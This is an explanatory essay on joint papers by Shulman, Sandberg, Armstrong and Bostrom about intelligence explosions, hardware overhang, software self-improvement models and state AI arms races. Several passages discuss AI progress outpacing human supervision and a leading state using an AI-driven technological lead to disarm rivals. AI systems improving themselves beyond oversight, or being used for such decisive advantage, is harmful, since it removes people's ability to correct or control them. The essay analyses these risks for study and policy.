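# Joint Papers on the Intelligence Explosion by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the Singularity Institute

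## The two institutes, the four authors and their papers

Between 2009 and 2016, four researchers wrote a small set of papers about the intelligence explosion and what would make it dangerous. An intelligence explosion is rapid growth in machine intelligence once AI systems can design better AI systems. Carl Shulman worked at the Singularity Institute, a Californian non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg worked at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group at the University of Oxford, and Stuart Armstrong joined them there during this period. None of the papers is longer than twenty-eight pages. The four researchers asked whether an intelligence explosion would be abrupt, whether states would race to set it off, what the evolution of human intelligence suggests about how hard AI is to build, and how much safety competing teams would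 give up to finish first.

### The intelligence explosion

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than any human could, that machine could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

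For decades academics mostly ignored Good's argument. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers restated it as numbered premises, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false. The AI theorist Marcus Hutter called the article the first comprehensive philosophical analysis of the subject in a respected philosophy journal. Chalmers thanked Shulman for comments on it, and the later joint papers rely on it for their account of what an intelligence explosion is.

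Chalmers used three labels. "AI" is a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument then runs:

- Equivalence: there will be AI, before long.
- Extension: if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
- Amplification: if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

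Each premise includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban, or a decision not to go ahead. This condition matters for the papers on races. In an extended abstract of April 2011, Shulman and Armstrong began with the point that humanity might choose to go slowly, but a state that fears its rivals has a reason not to.

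The argument depends most on the amplification premise, which Good's reasoning doesn't quite establish. Each machine could be more intelligent than the last without the total gain ever becoming large. If successive generations improved by 10%, 5%, 2.5%, and so on, halving each time, the total gain would never pass about 21%. An explosion requires gains that don't shrink too quickly. Chalmers also assumed, for the sake of the argument, that intelligence can be measured and compared between systems, which a critic might deny.

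People often confuse Good's idea with what Chalmers called the speed explosion. Suppose computing speed doubles for every two years of designers' work, and the designers are programs running on the computers. The first doubling takes two years. The programs then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after it six months. The total is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, or four years, after which the speed would in theory be infinite. Ray Solomonoff, an AI researcher, set out this argument in 1985. Chalmers said that physics would stop the process at some point. He also pointed out that the two explosions are logically independent, since machines could gain either speed or intelligence without the other.

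How fast the explosion would go is a separate question from when it would begin. In Chalmers's premises, "before long" meant within centuries and "soon after" meant within decades. Writing in 2010, he would have been surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, because he thought the obstacle was finding the right algorithms and that nobody had come close. But once human-level AI existed, he thought it not unreasonable to expect the remaining steps within years. The reverse view, that AI will arrive early and then improve slowly, is just as consistent.

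Predicting when AI will arrive also takes different evidence from predicting how fast the transition will be afterwards. People estimate the arrival date from trends in hardware, progress in algorithms, or the prospects for copying a human brain in software. They judge the speed by asking what a program could do that a human researcher can't. Anna Salamon (2011), of the Singularity Institute, gave some of the standard reasons for expecting a fast transition: software can be copied, and it runs faster on faster hardware, while a brain runs at a fixed rate. Those reasons hold no matter when someone writes the program.

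Logically separate questions can still have linked answers. In *Why early singularities are softer*, a blog post from the day after he and Shulman gave a talk in Munich, Sandberg (2010) argued that a later intelligence explosion would be sharper, because computers would have kept improving while researchers were still looking for the program.

### Oxford and California

Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 with money from the futurist and philanthropist James Martin. Martin gave Oxford over £70 million, then the largest gift it had ever received, but only a small portion went to the new institute, according to Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. The fullest history is *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* by Sandberg (2024), an insider who describes it as neither unbiased nor complete. He puts the funding from Martin's school at Oxford at £1.3 million for 2006 to 2012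 and £1.2 million for 2012 to 2014, the second sum through a programme on future technology. From 2005 to 2016 the school supplied about 60% of FHI's money, and the insurer Amlin and private donors supplied about 20% each.

In its early years FHI had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. They spent much of their time on the ethics of human enhancement, partly because the European Union funded it, and Sandberg recalls that they felt strong pressure to write papers that other academics would recognise as academic. AI worried them, but it was not yet a core part of their research. That changed after Bostrom started a book in 2009 on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential, and the chapter on AI unexpectedly outgrew the rest. That chapter became *Superintelligence*, which he published in 2014. FHI had only begun to turn towards AI when Sandberg and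 Shulman gave their Munich talk in October 2010, and it held its first conference explicitly about the subject in January 2011. The university closed the institute on 16 April 2024.

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute on 27 July 2000, according to the online *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Its stated purpose then was to build a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". By 2010 it had the more cautious purpose of working out the theory of safe self-improving AI and helping a research community form around it. Donations funded the institute. The investor Peter Thiel led a drive that matched gifts up to $100,000 in the winter of 2005–06, and five years later Jaan Tallinn, a co-creator of Skype, and Edwin Evans matched up to $125,000.

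Between 2009 and 2012 the Singularity Institute's staff wrote papers and ran a programme for visiting fellows and an annual public conference, the Singularity Summit. In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long critique questioning whether the institute could produce measurable results. The institute sold the Summit at the end of that year. On 30 January 2013 it changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and narrowed its work to mathematical research on AI safety.

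The two groups knew each other before they wrote papers together. The economist Robin Hanson, an FHI research associate, started the blog Overcoming Bias in November 2006 with FHI's support, and Bostrom, Sandberg, Yudkowsky and Shulman were early contributors. Yudkowsky spoke at FHI's 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks. Late that year he and Hanson argued on the blog about how abrupt an AI transition would be. Shulman wrote guest posts during the debate, and MIRI (2013) thanked him for them when it reissued the exchange as a book.

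### The four authors

Only Shulman's name is on every paper. He has a philosophy degree from Harvard, attended law school at New York University, and worked at the hedge fund Clarium Capital and the law firm Reed Smith. A biography on the website World Transformed, from his time as a research fellow at the Singularity Institute, describes him as studying different routes to machine intelligence and using existing data, such as evolutionary history, to assess their feasibility.

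It is less clear exactly when Shulman left the institute. Sandberg described him as "from SIAI" (the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence) in October 2010, and he had the same affiliation in April 2011. In early 2012 he was director of careers research at 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, according to Issa Rice's *Timeline of Carl Shulman publications*, though he may have held both posts at once. He had left by 30 October 2013, when MIRI (2013) announced a paper that he had co-authored "during his time as a MIRI research fellow". That phrase doesn't prove that he stayed past the change of name in January 2013, because MIRI also used its new name when referring to earlier years. By 2021 he was a research associate at FHI and an adviser to the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, according to the EA Forum's *Carl Shulman*.

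Bostrom, a philosopher with a doctorate from the London School of Economics, directed FHI throughout its existence. He had already written at length about observation selection effects, the biases that arise because only situations containing observers can be observed. That expertise is directly relevant to the paper about evolution. Sandberg joined FHI in January 2006, according to the *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*. Two years later he and Bostrom wrote a technical roadmap for whole brain emulation, the simulation of an entire brain on a computer.

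The April 2011 abstract lists Armstrong's affiliation as InhibOx, a company. He joined FHI as a research fellow in September 2011, and Sandberg's history gives the same year. The work on AI races therefore began as a collaboration between the Singularity Institute and someone employed at neither institute. It became a joint project of the two only when Armstrong moved to FHI and Bostrom joined the work.

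### The papers

Shulman wrote the earliest paper, *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009), alone and presented it that July at the European Conference on Computing and Philosophy (ECAP). In it he asked whether we can learn much about controlling AI from the record of nuclear arms control. Bibliographies, including Rice's, list no co-author, but at least one later essay also credits Armstrong, perhaps confusing the paper with the 2011 abstract, which discusses the same comparison.

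Shulman and Sandberg wrote *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010) for the Munich talk at the following year's ECAP, and it takes up eight pages in the conference proceedings. In it, they examine an argument for a high probability of human-level AI before 2060, which they attribute to other people. Secondary accounts sometimes get this wrong. Fabiano and ignoranceprior, in the wiki entry *Carl Shulman*, summarise the paper as arguing for that conclusion itself.

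In their 2011 abstract, a proposal for the edited book *Singularity Hypotheses*, Shulman and Armstrong promised a full paper containing "a simple game-theoretic model of a risky AI arms race". *How hard is artificial intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) is the longest of the set and was the first to appear in a journal. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an FHI technical report from October 2013, contains a race model with somewhat different variables from the one proposed in 2011, and has Bostrom as a third author. Its acknowledgements include Sandberg, so all four names appear in the document. When MIRI (2013) publicised the report in November, it again dated Shulman's contribution to the years of his fellowship.

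The journal version is dated both 2015 and 2016. *AI & Society* received the manuscript in April 2015, and MIRI noted its publication that July. FHI's list of publications gives it as Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) because it did not appear in a print issue until that year.

| Year | Paper | Authors | Affiliations at the time | Venue | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Arms control and intelligence explosions | Shulman | Singularity Institute | ECAP, July 2009 | Conference paper |
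| 2010 | Implications of a software-limited singularity | Shulman and Sandberg | Singularity Institute; FHI | ECAP10, Munich, proceedings pp. 463–470 | Published in proceedings |
| 2011 | Abstract on an AI arms race | Shulman and Armstrong | Singularity Institute; InhibOx | Website of the *Singularity Hypotheses* book | Extended abstract |
| 2012 | How hard is artificial intelligence? | Shulman and Bostrom | Singularity Institute; FHI | *Journal of Consciousness Studies* 19(7–8), pp. 103–130 | Journal article |
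| 2013 | Racing to the precipice | Armstrong and colleagues | FHI (Armstrong, Bostrom); Shulman had been a fellow of MIRI | FHI Technical Report #2013-1 | Technical report, 8 pages |
| 2015–16 | Racing to the precipice | Armstrong and colleagues | As for the 2013 report | *AI & Society* | Journal article |

Members of the two institutes also worked together on other subjects. In October 2013, MIRI announced a paper by Shulman and Bostrom on selecting embryos for cognitive ability. In 2012, Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, then of the Singularity Institute, studied the track record of predictions about AI. Armstrong later co-wrote "Corrigibility" (2015), on AI systems that accept correction, with MIRI researchers. Shulman also wrote alone. His *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) considered whether groups of copied minds might come to act as a single organism.

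## The software-limited singularity: why a late breakthrough would be abrupt

### The hardware argument

In the abstract of their Munich paper, Shulman and Sandberg attribute versions of the argument they examine to the roboticist Hans Moravec, to Solomonoff, and to the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge. The first premise is that computer hardware will keep improving exponentially, so processing power greater than a human brain's will be cheap within several decades. The second is that once it is, researchers will probably write the software for human-level AI, and then for superhuman AI, within about two decades. The conclusion is that human-level AI will probably exist before 2060.

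Sandberg's account of the talk, *Why early singularities are softer*, contains a longer version with later dates. In it, computers as powerful as a brain become cheap by 2040, say, and human-level AI follows within thirty years, leading to an intelligence explosion by 2070. This version leaves out Vinge and names James Martin, whose money had founded FHI, alongside Moravec and Solomonoff. The date moves from 2060 to 2070 mostly because it allows thirty years for the software instead of twenty. Shulman and Sandberg's own reasoning does not depend on which date is right.

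Sandberg found the hardware premise pretty plausible, and the optimism of the semiconductor industry's latest roadmap had amazed him. He found the step from human-level AI to an explosion moderately plausible, because people could copy a skilled AI and run it fast, and because evolution didn't shape humans to be good at AI research. Critics such as Jaron Lanier, Douglas Hofstadter and Chalmers had mostly attacked the premise about software. People could have a computer as powerful as a brain and still not know what program to run on it. Shulman and Sandberg largely accepted this criticism and asked what would follow if it were true.

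### Why software might lag

In their talk, Shulman and Sandberg found a real but weak link between better hardware and better AI performance in many domains. Faster machines had helped with chess, text processing, computer vision, evolving new algorithms and using larger datasets. Cheap computing had also helped indirectly, by drawing more clever people into computer science. But improvements in software often seemed to bring bigger jumps in performance. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown about a billionfold and the number of people in computer science about twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not grown nearly as much.

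Sandberg's explanation was that AI research has serial bottlenecks, steps that must be finished before the next can start. Important inventions are rare and depend on insights or efforts that don't scale with the number of researchers. Researchers also have to design an experiment, run it and see the result before they can go further. He suggested that 10,000 people working for one year probably can't beat 1,000 people working on the same problem for ten years. If that is right, extra money and graduates will not bring the software much sooner, and progress will be slow, intermittent and hard to predict.

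Evidence since 2010 gives more support for a link between hardware and AI performance. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson describe OpenAI's language model GPT-3 as basically a scaled-up GPT-2. GPT-2 mostly produced incoherent text, while GPT-3 could hold a conversation, translate and write working code. OpenAI also found that it could predict some properties of the later GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Software still mattered, and the same report attributes a large share of recent progress to better algorithms.

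### Hardware overhang

Sandberg treated an AI's effective intelligence as proportional to the hardware available to run it. A project with more hardware can run more copies, run them faster, or run a bigger and more capable version. So the size of the explosion depends on how much spare hardware there is when the first human-level AI works, which depends on what had been limiting AI progress.

If hardware is the constraint, researchers already have adequate software, or can find it quickly, and are waiting for machines powerful enough to run it. The first human-level AI will therefore appear on the biggest machine that anyone can afford. Sandberg's example was the future counterpart of Google's servers or of Sequoia, a supercomputer that IBM was then building. The project will have little computing power left to run more copies, and the explosion can go no faster than the hardware supply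 grows.

Now suppose that software is the constraint. Hardware becomes good enough for human-level AI, then keeps improving for years while researchers look for the right program. By the time they find it, the hardware is much more powerful than the program needs. This surplus, called the hardware overhang, lets the project run many copies of the AI, or faster or larger versions, almost immediately.

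A little arithmetic shows how quickly an overhang builds up. Let H be the year in which a leading project can first afford the hardware for one human-level AI, and let S be the year in which someone finds the software. If the cost of computing falls tenfold every g years, and S is later than H, then for its original budget the project can run about

10^((S − H) / g)

copies on the first day. If S is earlier than H, it can run about one. Shulman and Bostrom's 2012 article on evolution used a tenfold gain every 6.7 years, which is a doubling about every two years. At that rate a software delay of twenty years allows about 1,000 copies for the price of one. A five-year delay allows about six, and a thirty-year delay about 30,000. These numbers are only an illustration, since Sandberg put no figure on the overhang.

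The talk's conclusion is therefore that optimists about software should expect an early singularity whose explosion initially grows only about as fast as Moore's law, the regular doubling in the capacity of computer chips, while pessimists should expect a late and very sharp one. Sandberg thought it hard to argue coherently for a singularity that is both late and smooth.

I think the clearest way to see where this could fail is to notice that the calendar date does no work in the formula.

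The abruptness of the singularity depends only on the gap between H and S. Suppose a human-level program needs far more computing power than Moravec and the others assumed, so that H is 2080. If the software is ready by then, AI arrives in 2080 with no overhang. Someone who thinks that matching the brain takes a great deal of hardware can therefore consistently expect a late, smooth singularity. Sandberg could rule it out only because he found it plausible that cheap brain-equivalent computers would exist by about 2040.

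The formula also treats the software as something that researchers either have or lack. Programs usually improve gradually, and extra hardware can often compensate for an inefficient program. If someone can build a human-level AI with poor software and an enormous computer, a rich project will do so before anyone finds efficient software. The first human-level AI would then run near the limit of affordable hardware, even though software had been the harder problem. A large overhang is possible only if no amount of extra hardware can replace the missing idea.

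### What the authors proposed

Sandberg thought that sharp, unpredictable singularities were dangerous. After a long run of disappointing results, most societies would be unprepared for the breakthrough and would have little time to make the AIs docile. The first project to succeed would gain a large advantage, which would tempt competitors to compromise on safety.

Sandberg first suggested checking the analysis further. If AI kept making only occasional advances, so that software looked like the real limit, it might be important to have institutions in place for a late breakthrough. Researchers would need to recognise the risk, and governments would need incentives to constrain the spread of the technology and limit arms races. They might even slow Moore's law deliberately. Sandberg acknowledged that most groups would, almost by definition, fail to anticipate the event, and that few people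 have a reason to maintain expensive protections against something that seems unlikely. He also asked who would want to slow Moore's law.

The alternative was to avoid the late, sharp case by making something happen sooner. Removing the software limits on AI directly was presumably very hard, since nobody had done it. Whole brain emulation seemed more promising, because researchers could speed it up immediately by working on scanning technology and the relevant neuroscience. Emulation would arrive gradually if hardware was its main limit, but it would have an overhang of its own if the limit was neuroscience. Emulations might also produce insights that set off AI development, which Sandberg considered relatively good because an AI that arrived early would be short of hardware.

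This argument for accelerating a dangerous technology to make it safer is odd to read now. It depends on early arrival being gentler, and Sandberg's account leaves out a downside that affects whether it is.

### Training and running

Training a modern AI system takes far more computing power than running a copy of it, so once training is finished, the company can use the same computers to run many copies. The 2010 reasoning would seem to put these systems in the hardware-limited case, with little computing power left over for extra copies, because companies train their most powerful systems on about as much as they can afford.

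Forethought estimated in March 2025 that a company with enough computing power to train a frontier system could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, each producing about ten words per second. It expected the number to reach many millions within a few years. At 6.7 years per tenfold gain, software would have to be delayed about 35 years to create a surplus of hundreds of thousands of copies.

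Whether to call this an overhang depends on the definition. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) applies the term whenever enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when developers create the software, which is true of a training cluster. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* is narrower in one respect, since it concerns new algorithms that use existing computing power far more efficiently than the old ones did. The training-cluster case doesn't require such a gain in efficiency. Sandberg's overhang built up over years of waiting for the software, but this one results from how the system is built, even if the system arrives early.

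So the early case may be much less gentle than Shulman and Sandberg concluded. How much less depends on how much work each copy can do. The first systems to match human experts might need huge amounts of computing for each task. Forethought considers a system that must think for thousands of seconds to produce what an expert produces in one second. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand experts, and a few hundred thousand copies would do the work of about a hundred, which is close to the gradual start that Sandberg described. Better software would reduce the computing each copy needs, but at the recent rate, with efficiency doubling about every six months, a thousandfold reduction would take five years.

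The distinction between early and late breakthroughs therefore still holds, but less strongly. A long software delay adds to the surplus, but an early breakthrough can also have a large surplus if the system takes much less compute to run than it took to train.

### The software intelligence explosion

In the 2010 argument, the explosion starts on existing hardware and then depends on hardware growth. Eth and Davidson's definition of a software intelligence explosion assumes that hardware doesn't grow at all. AI systems that can do all the work of AI research find better algorithms, which let the same computers run more or better AI researchers, who find still better algorithms.

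Either idea can hold without the other, though they are easy to confuse because both involve software and a surplus of machine researchers. A project with a large overhang gets a one-time jump in the number of AI workers, but progress slows again after the jump if each further improvement is much harder to find than the last. A project with no overhang could start slowly and then accelerate if improvements come easily enough.

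Which of these happens depends on a number that Eth and Davidson call r, the returns to software research. It is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, where a doubling of software means that the same computers can do twice as much useful thinking. If r is above 1, each doubling of software takes less time than the one before, and if r is below 1, each takes longer.

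Forethought's toy model shows why. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same hardware runs two AI researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen. Two researchers need three months to write six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months to write eighteen, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. If instead each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the second takes three papers, which two researchers finish in a month and a half. Every later doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before, so the model produces infinitely many doublings in a total of eight months. Real software has limits, so at some point r must fall and the acceleration must stop.

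Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. With r at 0.7, each takes about 35% longer than the one before. If the first doubling took a month, software would still improve about thirtyfold in a little under a year. With r at 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last.

Researchers can estimate r before AI systems take over the work by comparing the growth of human research effort with the improvement in software. The research institute Epoch's central estimate for computer vision was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates elsewhere were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that game-playing systems need, and 3.5 for programs that solve logical satisfiability problems. All of these estimates come from periods when researchers had more computing power every year. After adjusting for fixed hardware, Eth and Davidson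 guessed that r is between about 0.5 and 2, which leaves open whether it exceeds 1.

Davidson and Houlden went further in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They assumed an AI that replaces each human researcher with thirty equally capable systems, each thinking thirty times as fast as a person. They ran many simulations, varying the initial speed-up, the value of r, and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. They estimated about a 60% chance that software progress alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten, where a year of progress is measured at the recent overall rate from hardware and software together. They warned readers not to trust the exact numbers.

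They had good reason to, as their estimate of r shows. They started from Epoch's 1.4 for computer vision, doubled it because a more efficient training method also produces a more capable system, and raised it to about 4 for improvements made after the main training. Then they cut it to 3 because the computing power for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer pick the easy discoveries that each new scale of hardware makes possible, and to 1.2 because returns should worsen by 2030. Every step is a judgement, and without the first doubling the estimate would end near 0.6, which means progress would slow down from the beginning. Small machine learning experiments support a factor of about 1.7 instead of 2 for that doubling, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5.

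Serial bottlenecks matter here too. If 10,000 people can't do in one year what 1,000 people do in ten, it isn't obvious why a thousand copies of an AI should do much better. In Davidson and Houlden's central case, which allows for this, multiplying the number of researchers by 30 makes software progress only 2.8 times as fast, while making every researcher think 30 times as fast speeds it up 5.5 times. On the same assumptions, a thousandfold increase in the number of researchers would speed progress up about eightfold. An overhang that arrives as extra copies would therefore speed up progress much less than its size suggests. One that arrives as faster thinking would help more, though the AIs would still have to wait for their experiments.

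In 2010, Shulman and Sandberg thought that a later breakthrough would be sharper. Eth and Davidson's 2025 view is that an earlier one is more likely to set off a software intelligence explosion, because r should fall as researchers use up the easy improvements. Both can be right, since the first claim is about the size of the initial jump and the second is about what happens after it. But together they complicate the idea of a late, sharp singularity. If the software took decades longer than the hardware, software is probably hard, and AIs doing the research would face the same difficulty. They might begin with thousands of copies and then find the next improvement as hard to make as humans found the first. It's also possible that one missing idea caused the whole delay and that everything after it is easy.

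The difference matters for policy because slowing Moore's law, as Sandberg half-seriously suggested, would shrink an overhang but do much less against a loop that needs no new hardware. Forethought points out that most proposals for governing AI rely on tracking computing power, and that rapid software progress would quickly make them outdated. It suggests that companies measure their software progress, report it to trusted outsiders, and commit to staying below some multiple of the recent pace, such as five times, until they have specific protections in place.

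### Whether computing power would hold it back

The strongest objection to a software intelligence explosion is that AI research is experimental, and experiments need computers. Beyond some point, more AI researchers would only be queueing for the same machines. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a note by Davidson, puts the objection into a formula that economists use for production:

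Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is computing power, L is the thinking done by researchers, and α is the weight given to computing power. The parameter ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. When ρ is negative, neither can fully replace the other, so the pace of progress has a ceiling however much thinking the AIs do. For example, if K is 1, α is one half and ρ is −0.2, then as L grows without limit, the L term shrinks to zero and Y approaches 0.5^(−5), which is 32. An unlimited number of superintelligent researchers could then make software progress only about thirty times as fast as today. If ρ is −0.4, the ceiling is about six times.

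Epoch's writers had argued from a figure close to −0.4, which economists estimated for labour and capital in American manufacturing. They thought bottlenecks this strong would end a software-only explosion before efficiency had improved even tenfold. Davidson replied that such estimates come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two, whereas in AI research it might change by many factors of ten. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, and are weak evidence about the effect of smarter or faster ones. And as algorithms become more efficient, the same computers can run more experiments.

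A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs count, and that their number stays fixed. Davidson replies that the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years, because training runs grew faster than the supply of computing power. If those experiments were the bottleneck, progress in algorithms should have slowed, and he says it didn't. This seems to me his best reply, because it rests on something that has already happened.

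He has less support for his claim that a ceiling below ten times today's pace is implausible. The claim is based on his own reasoning and on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited help.

Davidson came to think that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, in which case limited computing power would hardly slow the early stages but could matter a great deal later. He put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10–40%, defining it as at least a 100,000-fold improvement in effective training compute in under a year without more hardware. This is a stricter test than compressing three years of progress into one, so the figure doesn't conflict with the 60% above.

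An overhang would weaken the objection. Suppose computing power has grown a thousandfold while researchers were stuck and the amount of human thinking stayed the same. With ρ at −0.2 and equal weights, unlimited AI labour could then speed up progress about 3,000-fold instead of 32-fold, because thinking had been the scarce input. Computing power therefore constrains an early explosion much more than a late one. On this point the 2025 work supports Shulman and Sandberg's conclusion.

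### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, attacked the growth assumptions themselves. He was willing to grant that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines might approach the human level, but he doubted that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeded ours by several orders of magnitude. He called the growth assumptions "implausible" in the 2022 working paper of the same title, then softened this to "undersupported" in the journal version.

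In one model Thorstad criticizes, from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months. He compares this with forecasts of world population. The population grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known 1960 model extrapolated from past growth to predict an infinite population by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and demographers now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion. Anyone who predicts an intelligence explosion has to show that rapid growth would continue through many factors of ten, and Thorstad thinks such an extraordinary claim needs correspondingly strong evidence.

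His most concrete objection is that ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending, and by the 2000s they approved fewer than one. The chip industry kept Moore's law going between 1971 and 2014 only by hugely increasing its research effort, while the productivity of that research fell eighteenfold.

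The chip example is less damaging than it looks, because an explosion can happen even as ideas get harder to find. It requires r to be above 1, meaning that each doubling of research effort produces more than one doubling of performance. If chips doubled in capacity every two years from 1971 to 2014, they doubled about 21 times. Research effort rose eighteenfold, or about four doublings, so r for chips was around 5 even though ideas were getting harder to find. Forethought gives historical values of about 7 for computing hardware in general and 5 for the graphics chips used in AI, and says that both may be somewhat too high.

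For AI software the evidence is thinner, and Thorstad's demand for strong evidence carries more weight. Epoch's range for computer vision is 0.8 to 2.4, which includes values on both sides of 1. Nobody has observed the loop the models describe, in which AI systems do all the research and hardware is held constant. Davidson and Houlden's forecast is also much more modest than the model Thorstad criticised. They think ten years of progress in one year is plausible but unlikely, and they include limits at which growth stops.

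Shulman and Sandberg's argument assumes less than any of these forecasts. Their overhang doesn't depend on AI improving itself, because copies of a program can multiply on spare hardware even if nobody improves the program. But it does require hardware to keep getting cheaper while researchers look for the software. Thorstad reports that many forecasters expect Moore's law to end in this decade, and that most of the rest think it has already ended. If the cost of computing stopped falling in 2030, a program discovered in 2070 would have no more spare hardware per dollar than one discovered in 2030, so the forty-year delay would add nothing to the explosion.

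## The race between states: how AI differs from nuclear weapons

The more abrupt an intelligence explosion is, the more a small head start is worth. Sandberg touched on this in his account of the Munich talk, warning that the first project to succeed would tempt its competitors to compromise on safety. Shulman had already considered competition between states in his 2009 paper, and he returned to it with Armstrong in 2011, both times comparing AI with nuclear weapons.

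### The 2009 paper and the 2011 abstract

Shulman wrote *Arms control and intelligence explosions* in response to a dispute about regulation. Several authors wanted governments to slow AI research, so that people would have time to make intelligent machines safe and broadly beneficial. Some of those who expected an intelligence explosion replied that this would fail, because jurisdictions compete and any that held back would fall behind. They sometimes pointed to the failure to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. In his abstract, Shulman says he will discuss what distinguishes intelligent software from nuclear weapons, but he doesn't list the differences there. He does say that slowing down might matter because an intelligence explosion could be too fast for biological humans to deliberate about or supervise.

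People other than enthusiasts also argued that competition defeats regulation. Chalmers discussed the question with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy and reported a consensus that the American government would not try to prevent advanced AI, since that would only make it more likely that a foreign power developed it first. The online discussion *International cooperation vs. AI arms race* repeats the passage.

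Shulman and Armstrong distinguish AI from nuclear weapons in their 2011 abstract, "Arms Races and Intelligence Explosions". They argue that a small lead in AI research could produce a massive military gap, that the research itself could cause a catastrophe, and that governments would find an AI treaty harder to verify and enforce than a nuclear one. They conclude that states would gain more from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons, but would find it harder to coordinate. The historical dates and detailed reasoning below come from this abstract.

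### What a lead of a few months is worth

Shulman and Armstrong worried less about AI weapons than about how fast a state with advanced AI could invent other technologies. Drones had become much more important by 2011, but a state with slightly worse drones could still defend itself, or deter an attack, with older weapons, including nuclear ones. A government might run an AI Manhattan Project to get a few months or years of sole access to advanced systems, then use them to start an intelligence explosion. Rivals only months behind might then be many generations of technology behind until they had intelligence explosions of their own.

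A one-generation lead in weapons is seldom decisive. Shulman and Armstrong thought a lead of many generations would be much more likely to let the leading state safely disarm its nuclear-armed rivals.

They used the nuclear record to estimate how long a lead might last. The United States first tested a nuclear bomb in 1945, followed by the Soviet Union in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. The shortest gap was three years, and the early gaps would probably have been longer if Soviet spies had not infiltrated the Manhattan Project and Britain had not formally taken part in it.

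The size of the resulting gap is simple to work out. Suppose that the leader's research runs s times as fast as normal once its explosion begins, and that the rival's explosion begins L months later. By then the leader is ahead by

s × L

months of ordinary research. If the leader makes three years of progress in one year, a six-month lead becomes eighteen months. If it makes ten years of progress in one, the same lead becomes five years, and a lead as long as the Soviet Union's four-year delay becomes forty. That is roughly the distance from the biplanes of 1914 to the jet bombers of the 1950s.

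Forethought simulated these speed-ups in AI research. Military technology might advance more slowly, because people have to build and test the weapons.

The formula also assumes that the rival learns nothing from the leader. Shulman and Armstrong said that the full paper would weigh the leader's internal growth against the diffusion and exchange of technology. If the rival obtains each of the leader's discoveries d months later, through spies, publications or people who change jobs, the gap can't exceed s × d, however large the original lead. With a delay of two months and a tenfold speed-up, the leader is never more than twenty months of ordinary research ahead. So diffusion limits the leader's advantage, but a faster explosion requires faster diffusion to keep the gap equally small.

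Information could spread much faster than it did in the 1940s. The Soviet Union stole designs for a bomb but still had to build reactors and processing plants. A trained AI system is a file, so a spy who copies it has the system. To make full use of it, though, the rival needs about as many chips as the leader has, and chips are much harder to steal.

American policy now aims to limit China's access to advanced chips. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, the most advanced chip that China may buy under licence is Nvidia's second-tier H200. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres that Chinese customers rent. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying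 to build its own chips, and that it was probably many years behind. He has an interest in saying so, but if he is right, a lead in hardware could last a long time even if every algorithm leaked. The 2011 abstract contains little about hardware as a source of advantage.

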